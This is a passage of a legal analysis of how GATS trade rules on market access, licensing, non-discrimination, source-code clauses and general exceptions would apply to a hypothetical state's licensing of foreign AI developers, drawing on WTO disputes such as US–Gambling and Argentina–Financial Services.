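Much of the case could depend on State A's Schedule. If A had made the same commitments as the United States, N's home state could contest the refusal for both N's online sales and its subsidiary. If A had made India's commitments, and the panel treated AI as a computer service, the market access and national treatment claims would be limited to the subsidiary. N's data centre complicates this, because a query answered by the subsidiary's servers in A is probably mode 3 supply, while one answered by the parent company abroad is mode 1.

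### Training a model without selling it

A government might require a license to train models but not to sell access to them. Article XXVIII of the GATS defines the supply of a service to include its production, distribution, marketing, sale and delivery. N's home state could argue that training is the production stage of an AI service, so refusing to let N train a model restricts supply. A might answer that N produces its service each time the model responds to a customer, and that training only builds the equipment, just as building an aircraft is separate from operating a flight. This argument is reasonable but may fail, because the GATS applies to measures "affecting" trade in services, and a developer that cannot train a new model cannot sell access to it.

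It also matters where N trains its models. If N trains them at home, a rule about training inside A does not affect it. If A also bars N from selling models it trained abroad without A's licence, the rule restricts sales, and N's home state can challenge it on that basis. If N trains in its data centre in A, its home state must rely on A's commitments for local presence.

A laboratory that trains models only for its own research supplies no service, so a claim under the GATS would have little basis. A subsidiary that trains a model for a client, or perhaps for its parent company, does supply a service, but the relevant entry in a member's schedule may be software development or research rather than data processing. China allows foreign firms to provide software services locally only through joint ventures. India's Schedule covers research in engineering and technology, including information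 technology, with the same 51% ceiling on foreign ownership and no commitment on online supply. A member can therefore be free to restrict training even where it has promised to let foreign developers sell, and a licence that covers both training and sales, like A's, has to satisfy the commitments for each.

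## When a licence requirement becomes a prohibited market limit

Even if A's Schedule covers AI developers and keeps no limits on them, N's home state must still show that the licence is a kind of measure the commitment forbids. The GATS treats limits on the quantity of a service (Article XVI) much more strictly than licensing rules about its quality (Article VI). A government needs an exception to excuse a prohibited quantity limit, whatever the limit's purpose. A developer licence could fall under either article, depending largely on how A writes its rule.

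### The closed list and the licensing rules

Article XVI:2 defines its six limits precisely. A limit on the number of suppliers counts only if it takes the form of a numerical quota, a monopoly, exclusive suppliers or an economic needs test. Exclusive suppliers are a small group that the government authorises while substantially preventing competition among them. An economic needs test makes entry depend on whether the market needs another supplier, so a regulator that granted AI licences only when it saw unmet demand would be applying one. A footnote to the limit on output excludes restrictions on inputs. A national ceiling on computing power for training would arguably restrict an input, while a ceiling on the number of queries that developers may answer would restrict output.

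The panel in *US – Gambling*, the leading case on Article XVI, held that this list is exhaustive. A rule that is not on the list can therefore keep many foreign firms out of a market without breaching the article.

Until members negotiate detailed rules, Article VI:5 applies a test to licensing requirements, qualifications and technical standards. The test covers requirements that are vague or needlessly burdensome, and licensing procedures that in themselves restrict supply. The complainant must show that the measure undermines a specific commitment in one of these ways and that other members could not reasonably have expected it. The trade lawyer Joost Pauwelyn, in *Rien ne Va Plus?* (2005), stresses that both conditions must be met, and cites a WTO secretariat note suggesting that measures already in place in 1995 are exempt.

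An AI developer licence is too new for that exemption. But A could point out that N's home state relies on a 1990s entry for data processing to cover modern AI. A would argue that if other members should have expected that entry to cover AI, they should also have expected governments to license the dangerous kinds of AI. N's home state could fairly answer that a generic entry can extend to new services that nobody foresaw.

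The guidelines that negotiators used in 1993 place ordinary licensing conditions, such as minimum capital for a bank, outside Article XVI of the GATS. The article does cover a licence that contains one of the limits it lists, so a government cannot avoid it by calling a quota a licensing criterion.

### How a ban became a quota of zero

*US – Gambling* began after the United States jailed Jay Cohen, an American who ran an online sports-betting business from Antigua, for taking bets remotely in breach of the Wire Act of 1961. Antigua and Barbuda complained that American law barred its suppliers entirely, although the United States had entered "none" for limits on cross-border supply in the relevant part of its Schedule. The panel would not treat a "total prohibition" as a measure in its own right, so Antigua had to challenge particular statutes. It succeeded against three federal laws, including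 the Wire Act, but its claims against eight state laws failed on appeal because it had not argued them sufficiently.

In its defence, the United States relied on the wording of Article XVI:2(a), which covers limits on the number of suppliers "in the form of numerical quotas". Its federal laws banned a way of supplying gambling but contained no number, and it argued that the drafters had chosen the word "form" to exclude such laws.

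In the WTO's *United States* (2005), the Appellate Body started with the dictionary. "Numerical" can describe something with the characteristics of a number, and zero is a quantity. The Appellate Body then looked at the other items in the same paragraph. The GATS defines monopolies and exclusive suppliers as arrangements that a government creates "formally or in effect", and an economic needs test has no fixed form. The Appellate Body concluded that the paragraph covers limits that are quantitative in nature and does not require them to take a particular form.

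The Appellate Body acknowledged that the drafters plainly had limits above zero in mind. Tariff ceilings in the goods agreement are usually above zero too, yet a ceiling of zero undoubtedly binds. The Appellate Body also agreed with the panel that a member wanting to keep a complete ban would normally have left the sector out of its Schedule. Because some ambiguity remained, it turned to the 1993 guidelines, which list a nationality requirement for suppliers as an example of a measure "equivalent to zero quota".

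The Appellate Body upheld the panel's finding that a ban on one, several or all means of cross-border delivery is a numerical quota on suppliers. It reached the same result under Article XVI:2(c), which concerns the quantity of services, but declined to draw a general line between quantitative and qualitative measures. The United States defended its measures as protecting public morals, and that defence partly succeeded.

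### Pauwelyn's objection

Pauwelyn thinks the American laws regulated how suppliers provide gambling, by requiring them to do it face to face, and did not limit how many suppliers there could be. A quota sets a maximum number of suppliers. If it allows ten banks, an eleventh cannot get a licence however good it is. A regulation sets a minimum standard that a supplier can in principle meet. For example, a driving test for taxi drivers is not a quota, even though it keeps those who fail off the road. If every rule that excluded suppliers who failed to meet a standard counted as a quota of zero, Article XVI would prohibit most regulation in open sectors, and there would be little point in negotiating separate rules on licensing.

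Pauwelyn is not persuaded by the nationality requirement in the guidelines either, because it only excludes foreigners, whereas the American laws also banned internet gambling by Americans and let foreigners offer gambling in person. Pauwelyn adds that the ruling could force a government to allow remote gambling from abroad while still forbidding it at home.

If a quota had to contain an explicit number, a law stating that "all foreign services are prohibited" would escape Article XVI, which the panel considered absurd. Governments could also rewrite their quotas as regulations to avoid it. Pauwelyn replies that national treatment and Article VI would apply to most quotas disguised this way.

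A better reply is that the United States had promised access to services supplied from abroad, and a bookmaker can't deal with American customers face to face from Antigua. Passing the test lets a taxi driver drive the taxi, but a bookmaker can comply with the American rule only by giving up cross-border supply. Pauwelyn thinks how far a rule closes the market matters only to whether the rule discriminates or is necessary, but this makes a commitment on cross-border supply worth very little.

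Pauwelyn's fear about driving tests did not come true in the later case closest to licensing. In that case, a panel on Chinese card payments read the gambling ruling as requiring a limit that is quantitative in nature, and refused to infer one merely because China's rules favoured a domestic company.

### Four versions of State A's rule

A's cap of five licences is the easiest to classify because it is a numerical quota, and it breaches Article XVI in a sector that A opened without limits. Pauwelyn gives a limit of ten new banks, whatever their nationality, as an example of a prohibited measure, so critics of the gambling ruling would reach the same result. A might explain that its regulator can properly supervise only five frontier developers, but that would be an argument for an exception and would not make the cap a quality standard.

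If A removes the cap and licenses every developer that passes strict safety tests, the licence is a minimum requirement and falls under Article VI. The tests may be expensive and few firms may pass, but N could get a licence by improving its models or its security. N's home state would have to argue that the tests are vague, unexpected or more burdensome than necessary. Article VI measures the burden against the "quality of the service". A test of whether an assistant gives accurate medical answers clearly concerns quality, but a test of whether the same model could help someone build a weapon is harder for A to justify on that basis because it protects people who are not customers. A would argue that a service that endangers the public is a bad service, and no tribunal has decided whether the phrase covers this.

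A safety rule can also amount to a ban. If A refused to license any model above a certain level of capability, whatever precautions its developer took, no firm could qualify to sell one. The gambling panel found that a prohibition covering part of a committed sector can breach Article XVI, and the United States did not appeal that point. N's home state could describe A's rule as a quota of zero for advanced models. A would reply that customers can still buy AI services and that the rule only defines an acceptable product. The gambling ruling favours N's home state, but the comparison is imperfect because the American laws closed a whole channel of supply, while A's rule would leave that channel open for weaker models.

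Next, A might issue licences only to firms established in its territory. A WTO secretariat paper that Pauwelyn quotes lists "establishment requirements" among ordinary licensing requirements, which points to Article VI. But a developer that must serve customers through a local establishment can no longer serve them from abroad. If A had promised open cross-border supply, this looks like a quota of zero on online supply under the gambling ruling. The risk is lower if A requires only a local office or representative and lets N answer queries from servers elsewhere. Article XVI also separately prohibits requirements to form a particular type of legal entity or a joint venture, which limits the kind of establishment A can demand. N already has a subsidiary in A, so it would object to having to move its online business to that subsidiary.

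The fourth version has no cap and no local presence rule, only a safety test that no foreign firm has ever passed. Its text is identical to the second version's. Foreign firms may have failed because their models were unsafe, or because the regulator asks them for documents that only domestic firms can obtain. The number of failures alone would probably not prove a quota. N's home state would need to show who applied, how long each decision took, which criteria the failed applicants missed, and whether domestic firms took the same test. If the evidence showed that the regulator treated foreign and domestic firms differently, a national treatment claim would be more promising than a market access claim.

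### Card networks in China

*China – Electronic Payment Services* is the dispute that best illustrates the problem of proof. China UnionPay, a network owned by some 80 Chinese banks and created at the government's behest, processed card payments in the national currency. China required banks to join the network and put its logo on their cards, and required payment terminals in the national system to accept those cards. The United States complained in 2010, arguing that these rules together gave UnionPay a monopoly or made it an exclusive supplier.

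China had promised access for foreign companies with a local presence, but its Schedule required a company to have three years of business in China and two consecutive profitable years before it could apply to do business in the local currency. The WTO panel report *China* (2012) treats these as conditions that China was entitled to keep, and confirms that members may apply non-discriminatory licensing requirements in sectors they have opened.

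The panel then rejected most of the market access claims. Nothing in the Chinese rules prevented a bank from joining a second network, or a terminal from accepting other cards. Where no law named a single supplier, the panel wanted a monopoly to be proved with evidence that the rules made it economically unviable for others to operate, such as data on profitability, margins or demand. The United States had not provided any. The panel did find a prohibited monopoly in rules that reserved certain transactions involving Hong Kong and Macao to UnionPay, because those rules named one supplier, even though they covered only part of the market. By the same reasoning, A could breach Article XVI by reserving a single use of AI, such as hospital diagnosis, for one licensed developer.

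Hoekman and Meagher (2013), in *China*, criticise the panel for giving little weight to the obvious fact that UnionPay was the only supplier. Their criticism has force because a government that writes opaque rules also controls much of the evidence about them. But, as they note, foreign companies might have stayed away because the market looked unprofitable.

The United States did win on national treatment. UnionPay had guaranteed acceptance, while a foreign network would have had to persuade banks and merchants one at a time. China did not appeal, and it had until the end of July 2013 to comply. It reported repealing several measures, but according to press reports that Hoekman and Meagher cite, Chinese authorities had blocked a joint venture between Mastercard and a Hong Kong-based firm that year.

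In April 2015, China announced that it would open the market for clearing domestic card payments (The Star, *China to open bank card clearing market to Visa, MasterCard*, 2015). Foreign networks then needed permission to prepare, followed by a licence to operate. American Express received the preparatory permission in 2018, by which time Visa and Mastercard had also applied (Finextra, *American Express wins approval to enter Chinese payment card market*). A later trade deal with the United States promised a 90-day approval cycle (Finextra, *Mastercard wins approval to set up shop in China*). American Express got its licence in 2020, nearly eight years after the WTO ruling. Mastercard got permission to prepare in February 2020 but formal approval only in November 2023 (Mastercard, 2023), and it started operating in 2024.

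On 13 October 2026, Visa received permission only to prepare to set up a bank card clearing institution in China. According to Xinhua's *China approves Visa subsidiary application to establish bank card clearing institution* (2026), it has a year to prepare and must then apply to open for business. An analyst quoted in AsiaOne's *Visa gets approval to prepare for domestic business in China* (2026) called the decision a "goodwill gesture" towards Washington before a meeting of the Chinese and US presidents. If the analyst is right, the timing of Visa's permission depended partly on diplomacy.

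This is probably the nearest precedent for an AI licensing system that opens a market in law but not in practice. No later panel ruled on whether China's delays were illegal. The companies' own choices may explain some of the difference, since American Express and Mastercard entered through joint ventures, while Visa reportedly wanted full ownership. A card network's service changes little in eight years, but an AI model may be obsolete after a two-year wait for a licence, so even a lawful delay could be ruinous for its developer.

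### The 2021 Reference Paper

Some WTO members have since accepted more detailed rules on licensing. In December 2021, 67 of them concluded negotiations on the Reference Paper on Services Domestic Regulation, and a few more joined later. The participants include the United States, the European Union and China, but not India. The paper's rules bind a participant only once it adds them to its Schedule as additional commitments. The first of these commitments took effect in February 2024. Developing countries could claim transition periods for particular rules.

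A would therefore owe these duties only if it had included them in its Schedule. N's home state would not need to have joined, because Schedule commitments benefit all WTO members. The rules generally apply in sectors where the participant has made specific commitments, so uncertainty about where AI belongs in a Schedule also affects the rules.

A's regulator would have to decide without undue delay whether an application is complete, and process a complete one within a reasonable time. As far as practicable, it would also have to publish an indicative timetable and accept applications throughout the year. The paper sets no deadline in days, which leaves room for argument about how long a safety evaluation should take. An indicative timetable would still help N's home state, which could compare the time taken with the regulator's own estimate. Once A grants a licence, it must let the licence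 take effect without undue delay.

If A refuses N a licence, it must as far as possible give its reasons, either on its own initiative or when N asks, and explain how N may resubmit. A bare statement that N is "unsafe" would be hard to defend unless A had grounds for saying no more. The GATS does not require members to disclose confidential information whose release would harm law enforcement or the public interest, so A could withhold, for example, the details of a test of whether a model helps users make biological weapons. A could probably still tell N which part of the evaluation N had failed.

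The criteria must be objective and transparent, and the procedures must be impartial and adequate for applicants to show that they qualify. A footnote allows criteria to include a supplier's ability to meet regulatory requirements, such as those on health and the environment. This helps A with the problem about the meaning of "quality", because it suggests that a licence may protect people other than the customer. The paper also omits any general requirement that licensing be no more burdensome than necessary, which members had disagreed about for years. The provisional test in Article VI:5 still contains that requirement, along with a condition about reasonable expectations.

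The regulator must also decide independently of any supplier that needs a licence for the same service. The self-regulatory organisation that American officials are considering might not meet this requirement if established developers controlled membership and firms needed it to operate. A government could reduce the risk by giving the final decision to a public agency that is free to overrule the members.

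### Source code, algorithms and weights

A regulator may want to examine a system before licensing its developer. It could test the model through the interface customers use, or demand the source code (the instructions programmers write), the algorithms, or the weights. The GATS has no specific rule on such demands, though a complainant might argue that they are more burdensome than necessary. Several newer trade agreements restrict them directly.

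The wording of these clauses varies considerably across three agreements. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) links mostly Pacific countries and now the United Kingdom. The clause in the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) goes further by mentioning algorithms. The Trade and Cooperation Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom has a short prohibition followed by a longer list of exceptions.

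| Agreement | What a government may not demand | Room for regulators |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Source code of mass-market software, as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | Excludes software for critical infrastructure; allows orders to modify code so that it complies with the law |
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | Allows access for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court proceeding, with safeguards against disclosure |
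| EU–UK agreement, Article 207 | Source code, with no need for a link to a sale | Allows demands by courts and competition authorities, and by regulators protecting the safety of users online; general and security exceptions can cover certification |

A licence to sell AI services is very close to a "condition of sale", so requiring source code from every applicant would be risky under either of the first two agreements. A licence needed only for training is further from their wording, because a developer may train a model that it never sells. The EU–UK clause is not limited to such conditions and could cover both licences.

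The USMCA exception for regulators may not cover every licensing system. The term "examination" seems to describe what a licensing authority does, but "specific" suggests an inquiry into a particular firm or product rather than a standing demand on a whole industry. A regulator could more easily defend a request for source code if it identified the model, explained which risk it was checking, and inspected the code at a secure site instead of keeping a copy.

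Weights probably fall outside all three clauses, because they are numbers produced by training rather than source code written by programmers. USMCA defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result, and protects it only where the source code expresses it. The code that runs a model may describe such steps, but the weights are stored separately and do not read as steps. A developer could argue that the clause should protect the whole system because the code is useless without the weights. That argument makes commercial sense but is hard to reconcile with the text. These agreements may therefore protect a few thousand lines of fairly standard code better than the weights, which cost far more to produce and would let a thief run the model.

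Governments now agree less about such clauses. In October 2023, the United States withdrew its support for source-code rules in WTO talks on electronic commerce, saying it needed room to regulate technology at home, and the text other participants settled on in July 2024 contains no such rule. A's freedom to inspect N's code therefore depends on whether A and N's home state are both parties to an agreement that does contain one. If they are, A could avoid most of the difficulty by testing the model's behaviour through an interface and asking for code only when a result needs explaining.

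## Treating developers differently by home country

A's cap of five licences is a market access problem regardless of who holds them. Licensing P while refusing N may also breach the most-favoured-nation (MFN) duty, and favouring A's own developers may breach the national treatment duty. There is surprisingly little case law on how either duty applies to services, according to *WTO Appellate Body Report in Argentina*, an article on the leading case.

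### How the two duties work

For either claim, N's home state must prove that N and the favoured firm are "like" each other and that A treats N less favourably. Two firms are alike if they compete closely enough. To judge this, the WTO's Appellate Body adapted criteria from trade in goods in *Argentina* (2016), a dispute about Argentine tax and financial rules. The adapted criteria include the characteristics of the service, customers' preferences and official classifications. The Appellate Body declined to say in the abstract how much competition is enough. A panel considers the service and its supplier together, so evidence about a developer's conduct can matter as well as evidence about its model.

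A complainant can sometimes skip this market analysis. If a measure distinguishes between suppliers solely by origin, the panel may presume that they are alike. The government can rebut the presumption by showing that it relied on something besides origin, or that the difference it relied on affects competition between the suppliers. The Appellate Body expected the presumption to apply more narrowly to services than to goods, partly because regulation can shape both a service and what customers think of it.

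Treatment is less favourable if it changes the conditions of competition to the foreign firm's disadvantage, whatever the government's reasons. The government can therefore cite safety only when it argues that an exception applies or, perhaps, that the firms are not alike.

MFN, like national treatment, also covers rules that discriminate only in effect. Suppose A required every applicant to submit a safety certificate from its home regulator. The rule would name no country, but N could not comply if its home state had no AI regulator. A might rely on a footnote to Article XVII, under which members need not compensate foreign firms for disadvantages inherent in being foreign. But the Appellate Body has held that the footnote does not cover disadvantages caused by the contested measure, and A's certificate requirement causes N's disadvantage.

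### Argentina's list of uncooperative countries

Of the measures challenged in WTO disputes, those in *Argentina – Financial Services* most resemble a rule against firms from non-parties. Argentina classified countries as cooperative or non-cooperative on tax transparency. A country was cooperative if it had an agreement to exchange tax information with Argentina and the two actually did so, or if it had begun to negotiate such an agreement.

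Panama challenged eight Argentine measures that disadvantaged suppliers from uncooperative countries. When an Argentine borrower paid interest to a foreign bank, one measure taxed the bank's presumed profit at 35%. Argentina presumed that 43% of the interest was profit if the bank was in a cooperative country and 100% if it was not, so the tax on $100 of interest was $15.05 in the first case and $35 in the second. Other measures concerned reinsurance, access to the capital market, the registration of branches, and permission to buy foreign currency when taking an investment out of Argentina.

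As Tucker recounts in *How to Disappear a Panel Report* (2016), Argentina argued that banks in tax havens were not like Argentine banks, because they sold secrecy while Argentine banks sold a more legitimate and highly regulated service. But the panel noticed that Argentina's list of cooperative countries did not follow its own criterion, since some countries on it had signed no agreement and exchanged no information. Argentina even added Panama after the case had begun, although the two countries had no agreement and were not negotiating one.

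The panel decided it could not compare the two groups of suppliers on such evidence, and concluded that they were alike "by reason of origin". It found that all eight measures breached MFN. Panama had also challenged three of them under national treatment, but the panel rejected those claims because it thought Argentina was only offsetting an advantage that foreign suppliers gained from their home states' secrecy.

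The Appellate Body reversed all these findings in April 2016. The panel had said that the distinction was due to origin, but not that it was due exclusively to origin, so it could not presume likeness. It also had not finished examining Argentina's evidence about competition. The Appellate Body disagreed with the panel's reasoning about cancelling out advantages too, because it thought a government's regulatory concerns belong under the exceptions. WTO members adopted the report on 9 May 2016, according to the WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports 2016* (2016), so the result is final and Panama ended the case without a finding of a breach.

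The case leaves the main issue open, because the Appellate Body expressly took no view on whether the suppliers were alike. The United States, a third party to the appeal, also took no position on this in USTR's *U.S. Third Participant Oral Statement* (2016), though it thought the panel had misinterpreted the word "like". *National Tax Regulation, Voluntary International Standards, and the GATS*, an article in the World Trade Review, argues that the Appellate Body reached the right result with the wrong arguments, and warns that letting likeness depend on domestic regulation will lead to more confusion and litigation. This criticism seems fair, since both A and N's home state could cite the ruling. A would say that it permits distinctions based on regulation, and N's home state would reply that Argentina never proved its distinction made the banks different.

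The analogy with AI licensing has limits. Secrecy was arguably part of what a tax-haven bank sold, whereas few customers choose an AI developer because its home state doesn't supervise it. The Argentine tax on interest made foreign loans more expensive, while refusing a developer a licence removes it from the market. Argentina also treated a country as cooperative once it had begun negotiations, which is easier than joining an AI agreement.

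### Whether supervision makes a developer different

Suppose P's home state inspects P's laboratories and tests its models before release, and N's home state does neither. If both firms sell a coding assistant, and programmers in A switch between them when prices change, a panel would have good evidence that the firms are alike. A would need to show that supervision affects what customers buy. For example, hospitals might refuse to use models from unsupervised developers, or insurers might charge more to cover businesses that use them. Such evidence could show that P and N differ in health care but not in translation, which would weaken A's case if a single licence covered both.

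A could also cite a 2001 case on trade in goods, in which the Appellate Body held that a panel should have considered the health risks of asbestos fibres when comparing them with safer substitutes. By analogy, a dangerous model might not be "like" a safe one. But asbestos is dangerous whoever sells it, while N's model may be as safe as P's even though no official at home has checked it. N might be able to prove that its model is as safe by letting A test it.

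An analysis based on customers' choices does not account well for the most serious risks of AI, because most of the people at risk are not customers and some buyers may prefer a model with fewer safeguards. The danger that led A to require a licence may therefore do little to show that the firms are not "like", in which case A would have to rely on the exceptions.

The answer might also depend on the mode of supply. When N has a subsidiary and data centre in A, A's own inspectors can visit them, so supervision by N's home state matters less. When N answers queries from servers abroad, A knows much less about how N operates, and A has a better argument that P's supervision makes a difference. Soprana counts likeness among the concepts that AI may affect. Still, developers that sell similar models to the same customers are probably alike, whichever state supervises them.

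### An extra security check for gas operators

A government may prefer to examine foreign developers more closely rather than exclude them. The European Union did this with operators of its gas transmission pipelines, and Russia challenged the practice in *EU – Energy Package*. All such operators need certification. If someone from outside the EU controls the operator, the national regulator must also assess whether certifying it would put the security of energy supply at risk, and must refuse unless it has been shown that there is no such risk.

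The WTO panel report *European Union and Its Member States* (2018) found that the laws applying this rule in Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania breached national treatment. The EU conceded that the laws treated foreign operators less favourably, but argued that the general exceptions allowed this to protect public order. The panel rejected that defence. The laws were a breach because they imposed an extra condition that domestic operators generally did not face, even though regulators had so far granted every application. By the same reasoning, A could breach national treatment by adding a security review for foreign developers, even if all of them passed.

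Hungary had a related rule on takeovers of gas companies. The EU defended it by pointing out that the authorities could also block some purchases by domestic investors on the same grounds. The panel considered this irrelevant because one paragraph of the rule singled out buyers from outside the EU. A mostly neutral licensing law can therefore fail because of a single clause about foreigners.

Russia also made an MFN claim, which failed for lack of evidence. It argued that the European Commission had insisted on a security assessment in a case involving Russian interests but not in five cases involving other countries. The first case concerned Gaz-System, which operated the Polish section of the Yamal pipeline. The Russian company Gazprom owned 48% of the firm that owned the pipeline, but the Polish state owned Gaz-System, so Russia had not shown that the case involved a Russian supplier.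 Two of the five other operators had applied before the rule took effect in March 2013. The panel added that Russia needed to show that the rule discriminated through its design and expected operation, and that a few examples of how officials had applied it were not enough.

The European Union appealed the panel's findings on the security check. The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019 without deciding the appeal, which still appears to be pending. WTO members have therefore not adopted the report, and it is not binding, although later panels may find its reasoning persuasive. Pogoretskyy and Talus (2020), in *The WTO Panel Report in EU–Energy Package and Its Implications*, call the decision a good example of how WTO rules can resolve politically sensitive disputes pragmatically, which is optimistic given that the dispute has no final result.

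The gas rule resembles a developer licence because regulators decide whether each company may operate, and foreign control triggers an extra security test. The risks are only partly similar. A foreign government might order a pipeline operator to cut off supplies, just as it might order an AI developer to build a secret means of access into a model. Both dangers depend on who controls the company, but a model that helps users attack computer networks is just as dangerous if a local firm developed it. A would struggle to explain why it tested only foreign firms for that risk.

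### The claims about P and N

If A refused N because N's home state had not joined the AI agreement, that state would have a strong MFN claim. It would argue that A had distinguished solely by origin. A would reply, as Argentina did, that the real distinction was between two systems of supervision. Panama answered that governments always have some reason for treating countries differently, and the Appellate Body did not settle whether Panama was right. Even if A defeated the presumption of likeness, N's home state could prove likeness with evidence that P and N compete for the same customers. It could easily prove less favourable treatment, because P can sell its services in A and N cannot.

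A's position would be worse if membership of the agreement were a poor guide to how well a state supervises its developers. For example, N's home state might inspect laboratories strictly but have stayed out of the agreement because of an unrelated clause, while P's home state might have joined recently and not yet hired an inspector. A's list of parties would then have the same defect as Argentina's list of cooperative countries.

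If N failed a safety test that P passed, N's home state would have to prove that the test was discriminatory in its effect. Russia's experience suggests that one refusal and one approval would not be enough. The home state would have a stronger case if A's test relied on documents that only regulators in party states issue, or if A had passed firms from party states whose results were no better than N's.

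If A refused N a licence because it had already issued five, the MFN claim would depend on how A had distributed them. A queue open to every developer is neutral between countries. If A had instead reserved licences for firms from party states, the claim would be much the same as if A had refused N for coming from a non-party.

The national treatment claim compares N with A's own developers. A supervises those firms itself, so it might argue that requiring foreign firms to prove that their home country supervises them only puts everyone on an equal footing. The Appellate Body rejected similar reasoning in the Argentine case. A would be safer if it applied the same test to all developers. N may also have a right to national treatment as an investor under the BIT, but arbitrators apply that standard separately.

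### Recognising foreign licences

States that joined an AI agreement would probably want to avoid repeating each other's tests, and could do so by recognising each other's licences under Article VII of the GATS. Lawyers generally read the article as permitting some departure from MFN, on conditions that depend on how the member grants recognition:

- If A and P's home state recognise each other's licences by agreement, A must give other interested members an adequate opportunity to negotiate their way into that agreement or to negotiate a comparable one.
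- If A recognises licences from P's home state on its own initiative, it must give any other member an adequate opportunity to demonstrate that its licences deserve recognition too.

A must also tell the WTO about planned negotiations early enough for other members to express an interest before the substantive talks begin.

N's home state could benefit from the right to negotiate a comparable agreement. It might accept inspections of its laboratories but object to other parts of the AI agreement, such as export controls on chips. It could then ask A for a narrower agreement on licensing alone. A could not easily refuse to discuss one, but it would have no duty to reach a deal.

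Article VII also forbids a member from using recognition to discriminate between countries in applying its licensing criteria, or as a disguised restriction on trade. No panel appears to have interpreted these conditions. The article probably does not allow A to exclude N altogether. It lets A excuse P from a test because P has already met similar requirements at home, but that does not justify stopping N from taking the test.

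The EU's data protection law uses recognition by country, allowing personal data to flow freely from the EU to countries whose protection the EU considers adequate. Aaronson describes a complicated procedure involving the European Commission, a board of data protection authorities and the member states, and reports that only fifteen countries had qualified as of 2024. Companies in other countries can still receive data through means such as approved contract terms. India's 2023 data law allows transfers to any country except those the government puts on a restricted list. Neither law is a close analogy, because both concern transfers of data rather than permission to do business.

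International standards may help a government defend its choice of countries. Argentina said that its measures followed the recommendations of international bodies on tax and money laundering, but the Appellate Body's ruling on likeness did not settle how much weight such standards deserve. Article VII of the GATS encourages members to base recognition on multilaterally agreed criteria where appropriate, and Article VI requires panels to take account of international standards when they review licensing requirements. But Article VI covers only standards from organisations open to all WTO members, so A could not rely on the standards of a closed group of AI powers.

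### Three rules for firms from non-parties

A could choose among three rules for developers whose home states have not joined the AI agreement.

| Rule | What N can do | Main legal risk for A |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic refusal | Nothing, unless its home state joins | MFN, and national treatment where A has a commitment |
| Individual assessment | Take the same test as P and A's own developers | A test that disadvantages foreign firms in practice |
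| Recognition of equivalent supervision | Qualify through its home state's supervision | Denying N's home state a chance to negotiate or prove equivalence |

Automatic refusal is the simplest rule to administer and gives other states the strongest incentive to join, but it is also the hardest to defend. Without a waiver from other WTO members, A would almost certainly need an exception. In the energy dispute, EU law let regulators consider how a foreign country treated energy investors, and the panel observed in a footnote that this looked more like reciprocity than protection against security threats. A future panel might make the same criticism of a rule that punishes a developer because its government did not sign a treaty.

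Individual assessment is the safest rule under the GATS, provided that every developer faces the same test and evidence requirements. However, it is expensive because A's regulator would need enough staff to assess every foreign developer. The regulator might also have no right to inspect laboratories abroad.

Recognizing equivalent supervision takes less work because A relies on what foreign regulators have already done. But a foreign regulator may be lenient with its country's leading developer. N would also remain excluded if its home state didn't supervise developers, however careful N was.

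A could combine the last two rules. It would assess any developer that applies and accept test results from foreign regulators that meet its standards, whether or not their states have joined the AI agreement. P would probably still get its licence sooner than N. A should be able to defend a modest difference under Article VII, but if P waited two weeks and N waited eighteen months, N's home state could argue that A was using recognition to discriminate.

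## Safety as a justification under the general exceptions

If N's home state proves that the refusal breaches market access, MFN or national treatment, A can still win under Article XIV of the GATS, the general exceptions clause. Article XIV can excuse a breach of any duty in the treaty if A acted to protect an interest the clause covers. A must prove the defence, which has four steps.

### The four steps

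A must first connect its refusal to an aim on the article's list. Three of the aims in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, which contains the GATS as an annex, could cover AI safety:

- protecting public morals or maintaining public order
- protecting human, animal or plant life or health
- securing compliance with domestic laws, including laws on safety, provided those laws are themselves consistent with the GATS.

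The second aim suits a model that could help someone make a pathogen. The third is of limited use, because A cannot rely on a licensing statute that itself breaches the GATS. A would need a separate, lawful statute, such as a criminal law against computer misuse, and would have to show that refusing N helps to enforce it.

Public order could cover AI-assisted fraud or attacks on power networks, but a footnote allows this defence only against a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. The panel in *US – Gambling* understood "public order" to mean preserving a society's fundamental interests, as reflected in its public policy and law. Those interests would surely include working hospitals, but not the market share of A's own developers. The footnote does not apply to the protection of life and health, so A would probably rely on that aim first wherever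 the danger is physical.

The second and third steps, contribution and necessity, overlap. A panel considers how important the aim is, how far the measure contributes to it, and how much the measure restricts trade. The WTO's Appellate Body has said that a "necessary" measure is much closer to indispensable than to merely helpful. The complainant may then propose less restrictive alternatives. The defending state must answer these, but it does not have to anticipate every possible alternative. It can show that an alternative would not achieve the state's chosen level of protection, or that the alternative is not reasonably available because it is only theoretical, prohibitively expensive or technically too difficult.

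The last step concerns how the state applies the measure. The opening paragraph of Article XIV (the chapeau) forbids disguised restrictions on trade and arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where like conditions prevail. A state with a good reason for a rule can therefore still lose if it applies the rule unevenly.

### The defence of the American gambling laws

The United States went through all four steps when it defended its ban on remote gambling. It said the ban protected the public from money laundering, fraud, compulsive gambling, gambling by children and organised crime. The panel accepted evidence linking remote gambling to each of these except organised crime. The United States had offered no concrete evidence that criminals were especially likely to exploit remote suppliers. The panel agreed that the laws served public morals or public order.

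The panel nevertheless found the ban unnecessary, because the United States had turned down Antigua's invitation to negotiate. The Appellate Body reversed this finding because the outcome of a negotiation is unknown beforehand, so a panel cannot compare it with a ban. Antigua had proposed no other suitable alternative, so the Appellate Body held that the three federal laws were necessary. It also held that a promise of market access does not affect whether a measure is necessary. If A promised in the 1990s to open data processing to foreigners, its safety defence is therefore no harder to prove.

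The WTO's findings record that the defence failed at the last step because the United States had not shown that its ban also applied to domestic firms offering remote bets on horse races. Antigua named four American firms that took remote bets and, it said, were not prosecuted. The Appellate Body thought that a handful of cases proved little without evidence about the total number of suppliers, the pattern of enforcement and the reasons for not prosecuting a firm. But Antigua also relied on the Interstate Horseracing Act, which appeared to let American firms take bets on horse races by telephone or online where the states concerned allowed it. The United States replied that this civil statute could not implicitly repeal older criminal laws. The panel was not persuaded, and the Appellate Body left that finding in place. The United States had argued only that it did not discriminate at all,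 so it had no fallback argument that any discrimination was justified.

### Public morals and the Inflation Reduction Act

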